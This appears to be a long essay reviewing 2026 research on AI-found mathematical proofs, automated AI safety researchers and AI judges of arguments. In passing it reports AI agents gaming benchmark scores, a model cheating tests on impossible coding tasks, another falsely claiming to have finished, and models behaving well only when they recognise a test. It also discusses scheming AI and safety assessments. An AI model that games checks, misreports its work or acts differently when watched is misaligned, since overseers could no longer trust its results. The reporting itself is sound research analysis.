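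The result contradicted an assumption behind a large body of work, so the models were not simply repeating the field's accepted view. Two companies' models also succeeded within weeks of each other, which makes a single lucky sample a less likely explanation. Their success doesn't show how often either model would find the algorithm again, so the reasoning may still have been rare for them. Similarity between the models did no harm here, because one correct proof was enough.

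OpenAI's algorithm also shows why the method of selection matters. Leaving out constant factors, its exponent is n multiplied by

log log n / √(log n)

This fraction approaches zero extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, 1/2 when n is 2²⁵⁶ and 1/16 when n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the published algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

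A search that ranked programs by how fast they ran would probably have discarded this algorithm, because its advantage begins only with inputs far too large for any computer to try. FunSearch and similar systems depend on such tests, but only a proof could show that this algorithm was better.

### What a proof checker confirms

Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean as well as in ordinary mathematical language. Lean checks every step of a proof, but it can't check whether the formal theorem is the one the researchers meant to prove. Bill Gasarch's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that a mistake in translating a theorem can result in Lean checking a different theorem.

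AI models did much of the translation for Anthropic's result. According to the company's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), models wrote the Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. Models also compared it with the printed version. The headline could mislead, since Lean itself checks the logic. A blind spot shared by the models could affect the comparison with the printed argument, but it couldn't make Lean accept an invalid step.

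Checking whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem is much easier than checking the proof, because the statement is usually short. Szeider read the Lean statement of OpenAI's result and found that it expresses the intended theorem, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

Mathematicians also began to simplify the argument. Computational Complexity reports that, within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs, aiming for simplicity rather than the best possible bound. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described an even simpler refutation. An idea that people can rework like this is more useful than a bare certificate of correctness, because they can try it on other problems.

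While working with Claude, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released it on November 20, 2026. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, the Lean code runs to about 17 million lines. Within hours, Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon had each checked the proof by successfully compiling the code, although nobody yet understood its many steps.

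Compiling was the first of several checks. Sutherland also ran the code through a different version of Lean, so that a bug in one program would be less likely to hide an error. Another tool, called a comparator, checks whether the code has redefined key terms, which could make a difficult theorem trivial.

Some mathematicians found the result unsatisfying. Maksym Radziwill of New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about asking why something is true, which this proof didn't explain. Alpöge's attempts to get a readable version from Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages. A proof checker can therefore keep a correct argument from being discarded when no human judge would have the patience to read it, but it doesn't show which part of the argument is the new idea.

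### Known methods and new ones

These successes came from a much larger number of attempts. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. They included a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about how well algorithms can approximate difficult problems, and a faster method of multiplying matrices. Both results have Lean proofs. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, so it attempted more than 3,700.

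A success rate below 10% can still produce hundreds of discoveries if checking is reliable. But if a human expert had to spend a month on each attempt, most of that time would go to failures. This is the main reason for caution in extending the results to fields without proofs. The models may be equally inventive there, but nobody could separate the good ideas from the bad ones as easily.

It is harder to tell whether the successful proofs contain new methods or new combinations of known ones. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT draws on existing mathematics from several areas, as most human papers do. The 92 works it cites include studies of tensors and of octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Gasarch jokes in Computational Complexity that AI is "merely combining known ideas" while mathematicians come up with new ones.

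Barrier theorems offer a more exact test, because they prove that a whole family of methods can't solve a given problem. The best-known example concerns P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. An oracle is an imaginary device that instantly answers one kind of question. If all computers had access to one, P would equal NP with some oracles but not with others, so an argument that works equally well with every oracle can't settle the original question. A model that solved P versus NP would need more than any combination of such arguments.

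None of OpenAI's October results brought P versus NP closer to a solution. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that the problem needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. Fortnow also admits to having been wrong before. In 2022, an AI that could fill in the details of one of Fortnow's proofs still seemed a long way off, but less than five years later models were finding proofs themselves.

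Unsolved problems provide little evidence about whether models discard unusual reasoning. An attempt can fail because the model never wrote a useful idea, because it wrote one and abandoned it, or because it couldn't complete the proof. Lean checks only the proofs that a model submits, so the final count doesn't show which ideas the model abandoned. Researchers could look for useful ideas among these by saving the abandoned approaches from failed attempts and giving each approach more time, much as Zhou and Li did when they supplied the openings that their Countdown model no longer chose.

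## Experiments with automated safety researchers

Proof checkers are of little use in most AI safety research, but for some safety problems a program can score solutions numerically. In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which automated researchers, AI agents that propose ideas and run experiments with little human direction, worked on such problems for days. Both studies tracked which kinds of methods the agents tried. Their results seem to conflict on whether a narrow range of ideas holds research back.

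### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model on labels from a less capable one. It stands in for the future problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The agents could train the student on the teacher's labels, some of which were wrong, but never saw the true labels.

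Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on true labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace for writing code and training models. The agents shared findings and code with each other, and a server returned the PGR of any predictions they submitted.

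The human baseline came from tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whichever version happened to suit the test questions, so the score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

### One prompt or nine

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Every agent in one team got the same prompt, while each agent in the other also got its own short, deliberately vague research direction. One direction, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation (drawing out what a model knows without using labels). Others were to study the model's internal activity or change how much weight each training example gets.

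The team with different directions improved faster and reached the higher score, while the agents with identical prompts soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Even so, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents with identical prompts reached a PGR almost three times the human baseline, which puts it a little below 0.7.

To measure the range of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each one into one of eleven families: self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curricula, model internals, evolutionary methods and "other". At each stage of the search, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use:

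H = −Σ p_f log₂ p_f, over all families f

Here p_f is the share of active agents whose current idea belongs to family f. If all nine agents work on self-training, the entropy is 0 bits. If six work on self-training and three on ensembles, it is 0.92 bits, and if all nine work in different families, it is 3.17 bits. Entropy fell quickly when the agents were given identical prompts, because they concentrated on a few families such as self-training, but they stayed spread out when given different directions.

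During development, the researchers tried giving the agents more detailed instructions by having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but progress was much slower. The pool was heavily skewed toward self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed in practice, and the agents wasted compute by continuing to pursue them after the first bad results.

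The comparison has a serious weakness, because there was only one team of each kind. The nine agents read one another's findings, so their results were not independent, and one lucky discovery could raise the whole team's score. The difference between 0.97 and 0.7 is large, but without repeated runs it is hard to know how much of it was due to chance.

The variety also came from people, who proposed the directions. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes this as the only meaningful role humans played in the research.

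### Methods the researchers didn't expect

The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' methods as simple and intuitive, but call a few "alien", including Overlap Density. Overlap Density reached a PGR of 0.75, higher than the team with identical prompts achieved.

Overlap Density selects which of the teacher's labels to use for training. It scores each example partly from the strong model's internal representation of it, which is a list of numbers, whereas a simpler method keeps the labels that the teacher is most confident about. An example scores higher if the teacher's label can be predicted from those numbers, if examples with similar numbers have the same label, if it has many close neighbours, and if the teacher is moderately uncertain about it. The student then trains on the top-scoring half.

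The method makes sense because a label that disagrees with those of similar examples is often wrong. But it can also discard correct labels for unusual examples, much as a majority vote discards correct minority answers. The method surprised the researchers, but Claude might propose it readily, so its success doesn't show that the agents preserved an idea that was rare for them.

Wen and colleagues argue that agents may be better than simpler search programs at rescuing an idea that fails at first. An evolutionary search that sees only the final score might abandon a whole approach after one bad result. An agent can read the training logs, find that the model's updates had become too large, change the settings and try again. Their evidence comes from development runs, not a full-scale comparison.

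### What carried over to other tasks

A method can score well by exploiting a quirk of one dataset. Wen and colleagues therefore used two successful methods from the chat task to train models to judge whether mathematics solutions and computer programs were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it still doubled the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code.

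A trial with a larger model was less successful. The researchers used Anthropic's production training system to apply one method to Claude Sonnet 4, and the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the trial didn't test the method that had scored 0.97. They suspect that they measured Sonnet's preferences too crudely, by having it choose between two replies with a single token.

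Testing on small models can also lead agents to discard good ideas. Methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed in these experiments, but Wen and colleagues think these methods might work on more capable models. If so, the agents would have rejected them because the scores, though accurate, came from models that weren't capable enough.

### Ten alignment failures

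*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten familiar problems instead of one open problem. These included deception, power seeking, hallucination, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks, in which a disguised harmful request gets past a model's safeguards. For each problem, the researchers chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for a training method that reduced the failure.

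Four other agents first wrote a survey of published methods. The five researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each cycle, a researcher read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, proposed a method and described it in a short paper. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the result for the others. A monitor blocked methods that copied answers from a stronger model.

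A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes. Its overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. If it closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it doesn't improve one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero. This stops narrow fixes from winning, but it also gives no credit to an idea that works on two of three benchmarks and fails on the third. The agents could still notice such an idea because they also saw the result for each benchmark.

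According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the models' scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten failures, in some cases by about 12 points. These drops were too small to fail the study's check for lost abilities.

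Using several benchmarks probably helped the methods carry over to other tests. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related test and widened it by 11.9% on another.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in the field wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it was probably partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

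In both studies, some agents tried to game the score, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they caught.

### Breadth of ideas and human guidance

Chen and colleagues also sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families and used entropy to measure the breadth of ideas. The agents often converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. During the runs, breadth stayed roughly level or fell slightly while scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues conclude that breadth of ideas doesn't correlate with performance.

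This is weak evidence that breadth doesn't matter. The researchers compared diversity with the best score so far, which can never fall, so it would rise whether the search was broad or narrow. The average team reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its run, which Chen and colleagues describe as the exploratory phase. That doesn't show that breadth helped either, because early improvements are usually the easiest.

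Their experiments with human ideas are more informative. They compared 30 runs that started from a human proposal with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The guided agents first had to implement the proposal faithfully, and could then change it or abandon it for something better. Both groups reached similar scores. However, all the agents in a guided team started from the same proposal, so the experiment tested whether a human or an AI should choose the starting point, not whether a team benefits from having several starting points.

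A smaller experiment on jailbreaks compared teams with different starting guidance. Seven teams started without a human proposal, seven shared one proposal, and seven gave each of their five agents a different one. The teams with five proposals began with a wider range of ideas, at 1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5 for those with a shared proposal, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the entropy of eleven methods when ten belong to the same family. Neither kind of guidance improved the results, and the unguided teams finished slightly ahead.

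### Why the results need not conflict

The table compares the experiments that varied the agents' starting directions.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision | Jailbreaks |
| Agents in each team | Nine (Claude Opus 4.6) | Five (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Different starting points | Nine vague directions | Five detailed human proposals |
| Teams of each kind | One | Seven |
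| Did the agents stay spread out? | Yes | No, they converged within about 20 methods |
| Effect on the score | Large gain | No gain |

The nine vague directions kept the agents working on different approaches, while the five detailed proposals did so only briefly. The jailbreak experiment therefore shows that a varied start isn't always enough to keep agents on different approaches, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the variety had lasted. The leaderboard may have drawn agents toward whichever method was ahead. Sharing findings and code doesn't by itself force agents to converge, since agents in the first study shared both too.

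Sharing results may also be worth some loss of variety. On sycophancy, a team whose members could see one another's results closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% for a team whose members couldn't. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs can differ by more than these 6.2 percentage points.

Variety also helps less when the obvious approach is likely to work. Suppose each direction has a 20% chance of leading to a strong method. Nine agents working in nine independent directions then have an 87% chance of at least one success, compared with 20% if they all work in the same direction. If the obvious direction instead has a 90% chance and the others still have 20%, spreading out raises the team's chance only from 90% to 98%, and leaves one agent rather than nine to refine the most promising approach.

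This could explain much of the difference between the studies. The agents working on jailbreaks could read a large literature of tested defences before they started. In weak-to-strong supervision, the published methods that the researchers tuned had recovered less than a quarter of the gap.

Agents that settle on the wrong family of methods can still miss most of the possible improvement on a well-studied problem. When Chen and colleagues restricted agents to supervised fine-tuning on sycophancy, the best method closed 6.0% of the gap, compared with 26.4% without the restriction. However, agents can change course when another method scores better. On jailbreaks and on models' tendency to conceal uncertainty, they switched from fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through.

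Running more teams may not add much variety. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes two separate runs with different Claude models that arrived at the same main piece of evidence without anyone suggesting it.

### Good ideas that the measurements could miss

Neither study measured whether the agents discarded correct but unusual ideas. Both counted families of methods and recorded scores. If an agent dropped a good idea because of a coding error, the entropy wouldn't reveal the mistake, and the score would make the idea look bad. The families are also broad. Overlap Density and the simple rule of keeping the teacher's most confident labels would probably both count as data filtering, so entropy can't show whether a team explored beyond that rule.

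Chen and colleagues tested whether pushing agents toward unusual methods could help. On sycophancy and power seeking, they allowed training only if a Claude model rated the proposed method above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The filtered search scored higher than the ordinary search on sycophancy and about the same on power seeking.

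The results changed when the researchers tested the winning methods with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations. The more novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model. The ordinary search had therefore failed to find or passed over an unusual method that worked better against power seeking. However, the researchers ran only one filtered search for each failure, and AI ratings of novelty can be unreliable.

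Choosing only the top method on the leaderboard can also discard equally good ones. In a Petri audit for deception, where lower scores are safer, the winning method scored 5.7 and one near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, a difference within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the winner scored 2.1 and a middle-ranked method scored 2.5. These are only two comparisons, but they suggest that much of the ranking among the better methods had little to do with how safely the models behaved in conversation.

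All these agents could check their ideas against a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work on research questions that had no such score. The agents rejected hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-made or synthetic datasets, and gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours.

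## Safety arguments that no test can check

Much AI safety research resembles the open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents, because it has no score to work toward. A program can count how often a model lies in test conversations, but it can't establish whether those conversations predict how the model would behave with real power, whether researchers have overlooked a threat, or how much evidence ten encouraging results provide together. People and models have to settle such questions by argument. Whether a correct but unusual argument is accepted therefore depends entirely on its reviewers, because no test can show that they were wrong to reject it.

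### How a safety assessment can go wrong without sabotage

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on keeping their successors safe. The paper assumes that the agents aren't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal, and examines what could still go wrong. Under this plan, agents and people study the next model and combine their findings into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor.

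The argument depends on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if people systematically misjudge the results. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Deciding what an honesty test on a small model implies about a far more capable one is both fuzzy and hard to supervise, and researchers can't settle it by putting the capable model where it could do serious harm and watching what happens.

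A single study can contain errors because agents that learn from flawed human judgements learn the flaws too. Combining studies can also produce errors, even when each study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would lower the probability to about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the theory they share is wrong, in which case they provide no evidence and the probability is still 50%. The overall probability is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. A good objection to the shared theory would have revealed the problem, so an error can go undetected when an unusual argument is lost.

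Most of the paper is about undetected errors. The table's middle column follows the paper's argument, and the last column extends the same steps to lost arguments.

| Step | Undetected errors | Lost unusual arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards work that reviewers approve | The errors that remain are those reviewers miss | Agents learn to avoid sound arguments that reviewers reject |
| Agents make mistakes unlike human ones | Reviewers don't know where to look | No direct effect |
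| Agents share weights, data and training | One error recurs in many studies | One objection is missing from many studies |
| Agents produce research in large volumes | Reviewers check in haste | Reviewers read only what a filter passes |
| Agents use arguments that people can't follow | People accept wrong ones | People reject right ones |
| Someone combines the studies | Shared assumptions make the result overconfident | An objection to a shared assumption may count as one result among many |

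Bowkis and colleagues touch on lost arguments. They list choosing research directions as one of the hard-to-supervise tasks, and they note that whole scientific fields have refused to adopt well-supported ideas.

On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Researchers caught these errors, so the figures don't show how many go undetected. The claim that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones rests on reasoning, not on a measured comparison.

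The reasoning is strongest on the consequences of a mistake. In most sciences, later results expose earlier errors, but an error in a safety assessment may become apparent only after the developer has deployed a dangerous model.

### A hundred reviews that count as five

A developer could have many models review each argument, but this helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives a standard formula for the effect. Let n reviewers each be right or wrong with variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. The share of reviewers who are right then has variance

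σ²/n + ((n − 1)/n) r σ²

A group of n_eff independent reviewers would have variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For example, 100 reviews with a correlation of 0.2 count as 100/20.8, or about 4.8 independent reviews. A thousand would count as just under five, because the effective number of reviews, n_eff, cannot exceed 1/r.

Measured correlations can be higher than that. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas the rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Across three datasets, ten human labels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent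 labels, although this estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

Better models can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of replies from a general benchmark. Each model was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent models. When five weaker open models joined a panel of six leading ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 independent models. The accuracy of its majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached as a panel of three.

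The effective number therefore doesn't predict how often a panel is right. Aksu proves that the accuracy of a very large panel depends on how often shared causes make its members less likely than not to be right. When an argument falls in such a blind spot, adding reviewers makes a wrong verdict more likely, just as extra votes do when a model's most common answer is wrong. A correct argument that looks strange to every reviewer could easily fall in such a blind spot.

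A developer could instead keep any argument that at least one reviewer supports. If each of ten independent reviewers has a 20% chance of recognising a good objection, at least one will do so 89% of the time, but the chance stays at 20% if all ten always give the same verdict. This rule would also let through many more bad arguments.

### What a strict filter loses and a loose one costs

As another illustration, suppose that one in 1,000 of the agents' proposals is a valid but unusual objection to a safety assessment, and that another 200 in 1,000 are unusual and wrong. Without a filter, the chance that at least one valid objection in 1,000 proposals reaches a person is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If a filter passes only a tenth of valid objections, that chance falls to 9.5%.

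The table compares three ways of handling the unusual proposals. The last two columns are averages.

| Filter | Valid ones passed | Wrong ones passed | Chance that a valid one gets through | Proposals people read | Read per valid one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 63% | 201 | 201 |
| Rejects anything unusual | 10% | 10% | 9.5% | 20 | 201 |
| Partly separates right from wrong | 80% | 20% | 55% | 41 | 51 |

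The filter that rejects anything unusual saves reading time, but the proposals it passes are no more likely to be right than a tenth of all proposals picked at random. A filter is worth using only if it passes valid objections at a higher rate than wrong ones.

Whether people can read everything depends on how much there is. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), experts took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate each short critique of a short text. At that rate, reading 201 objections would take 17 to 50 hours, which is little time to spend on finding a serious flaw before deployment. With a million proposals, it would take at least 17,000 hours, and real safety arguments are often longer.

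These figures also depend on people recognising a valid objection when they read it. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of legal arguments and chose from each pair the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by chance.

### How models judge philosophical arguments

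The closest thing to a test of whether models reject good objections comes from philosophy. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote counterexamples to definitions of everyday concepts. When a game was defined as an activity done for fun, the model offered the example of a professional poker player who is too stressed to enjoy playing. Drucker, Mahowald, three philosophy graduate students and the model then judged 60 counterexamples. The model accepted 60% of them, while the people accepted 32% on average.

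The model's verdict differed from a person's in 108 of 300 comparisons. In 96 of these, the model accepted a counterexample that the person rejected, and in the other 12 it rejected one that the person accepted. These figures imply that the model rejected about an eighth of what people accepted and accepted nearly half of what they rejected. A filter with the same error rates in the illustration above would pass most of the valid objections, but people would still have to read about 110 proposals for each valid one.

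This is some evidence that models don't dismiss good objections, but little evidence about how they treat rare ones, because Opus wrote the counterexamples itself and nobody sorted them by how unusual they were. Pairs of human judges also agreed on only 57% to 78% of the items.

Objections became wrong more often as the obvious ones ran out. When Opus repeatedly proposed counterexamples to a definition and revised it, it judged 69% of the first counterexamples valid, but only 17% to 30% of those in rounds six to ten. Opus judged more leniently than people did, so the true shares were probably lower.

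Cooper and colleagues' dataset covers AI safety along with decision theory, ethics and politics. In one example, Claude Opus 4 approved a familiar objection to an argument it didn't fit. The argument is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique at or near zero, since the premise only reports what someone believes. The model gave it 0.9 out of 1 and called the supposed mistake a well-known fallacy. The experts gave high marks to a critique of the second premise, because calling all of someone's moral beliefs true is itself a moral claim.

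Cooper and colleagues also worried that safety training might make models worse at questioning accepted ideas. They found no clear sign of this, since more capable models were usually better at rating critiques. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference, perhaps because developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming.

Models have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines an expanded version of the dataset with tests of consistency and decision theory. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

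However, these scores measure average agreement with experts. According to Epoch AI, the score on the dataset of critiques is the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. The dataset has 1,461 arguments, so wrongly rejecting the two or three most unusual good ones would barely change a model's score.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) also compares model judges with people. The larger judge agreed with each of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. A judge could do this while sharing every blind spot the experts have in common, and a model trained on its verdicts would learn to argue within the same limits.

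Training on a few hundred expert ratings can correct some of an AI judge's errors. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that Qwen 3.6-27B gave scores of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written critiques that an expert considered nearly worthless, but to only 10% of equally poor human-written ones. After training, it scored none of them that high. It also ranked critiques more accurately overall, so it hadn't simply become stricter. Rewording a critique barely changed its rating, whereas AI judges of novelty often changed their verdicts when their instructions were reworded. But the post doesn't report how often the trained judge gave low ratings to good critiques, the error that would cause a sound objection to be discarded.

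None of these experiments measures how often AI judges reject safety arguments that are correct but unusual. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research that people completed after the models' training data ended, so that the researchers know the right answers but the models don't. The same approach could work for objections. Researchers could collect some that experts first dismissed and later accepted, mix them with others that turned out to be wrong, and count how many of each kind a judge rejects.

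### Can researchers make the problem measurable?

Jan Leike of Anthropic argues in *Alignment is not solved* that much safety research can avoid relying on such judges. For example, weak-to-strong supervision is scored by how much of the performance gap it recovers. Automated audits measure how often a model misbehaves, and automated attacks test its safeguards. For other problems, researchers could write a scoring guide and refine it until it is hard for models to exploit.

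Leike's evidence includes audits in which Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much better than Opus 4 had six months earlier. The researchers worried that the model might be behaving well only because it recognised that it was being tested. They found and removed a set of training data that made this recognition more likely. The final model recognised tests less often and misbehaved less. Researchers can therefore sometimes investigate by experiment whether a test measures what it should.

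This works best for threats someone has already identified. Anthropic's two experiments with automated researchers both gave the agents a problem and a way to score their work, and neither required them to find a danger that nobody had listed. Researchers have no score for a threat they have overlooked, and it may take an unusual argument to show that they need one.

Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. One proposed way around them is to let models try many things, filter the findings, and replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication would catch flukes but not a false assumption shared by every repetition. The filter could also discard a strange but correct finding before anyone tried to replicate it.

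Leike also points out that researchers spend only a small fraction of their time on decisions that require taste. But a quick decision about which threats to study can determine what a year of experiments could find. A reader commenting below the post similarly objects that small judgements run through the whole research process, including what to plot and which patterns to flag. People couldn't check all of these separately, and closely related models might get the same ones wrong.

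Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in the 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*. Carlsmith distinguishes work that improves a number, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. People have a good record of evaluating empirical science but a weak one with conceptual research, as lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating empirical safety research first. The agents could then run many experiments on ways to evaluate conceptual work, such as breaking a question into parts, having models debate it, or examining a model's internal activity.

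Conceptual questions can also become empirical. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now test some ideas about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical. Relativity counts as empirical under this distinction, despite its new concepts, because physicists could check its predictions. An unusual safety argument is much less likely to be discarded if someone can derive a testable prediction from it, since an experiment can then support it against sceptical reviewers.

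The results are hard to carry over to arguments that make no such prediction. A method of debate might reliably expose errors in physics problems with known answers and still fail on a question about an AI system that nobody has built. Bowkis and colleagues object that researchers can't measure this transfer without some way to evaluate answers to the harder question. Even if researchers break the question into parts, someone must still judge how relevant each experiment is and how its result combines with others. Debate is also weak on unusual arguments, because a model rewarded for persuading a judge has little incentive to raise a correct objection that the judge will reject.

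Carlsmith accepts part of this, agreeing that experiments are harder to run where the truth is hard to establish, and that even a safety case for an AI researcher of human ability is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence. The proposal still seems a sound way to reduce undetected errors, since better tools for examining models would catch some of them. It does less to protect unusual arguments unless researchers also measure what their evaluation methods reject.

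### Human fields reject sound ideas too

Human reviewers are a poor standard of comparison if they also discard good arguments. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment cast doubt on it, but physicists gave it up only after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. AI safety is a young field whose researchers share many assumptions, so its reviewers may well reject sound ideas too.

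Physicists had much more time to correct their mistake than AI developers have. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 within about six months in 2025. This is a reason to worry if reviewers, whether people or models, are slow to accept any safety objection.

Disagreement among people may also help protect unusual ideas, because an argument that most experts dismiss can survive if one of them finds it convincing and keeps working on it. Kohli estimates that human judgements are about twice as independent as those of models, which suggests that a group of people is more likely to include such an expert. But the sentence-labelling task is far from safety research, and Opus was more willing than the philosophers to accept a counterexample. Nobody has yet compared how often people and models reject the same sound safety objections, so it is unclear which would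 reject more of them.
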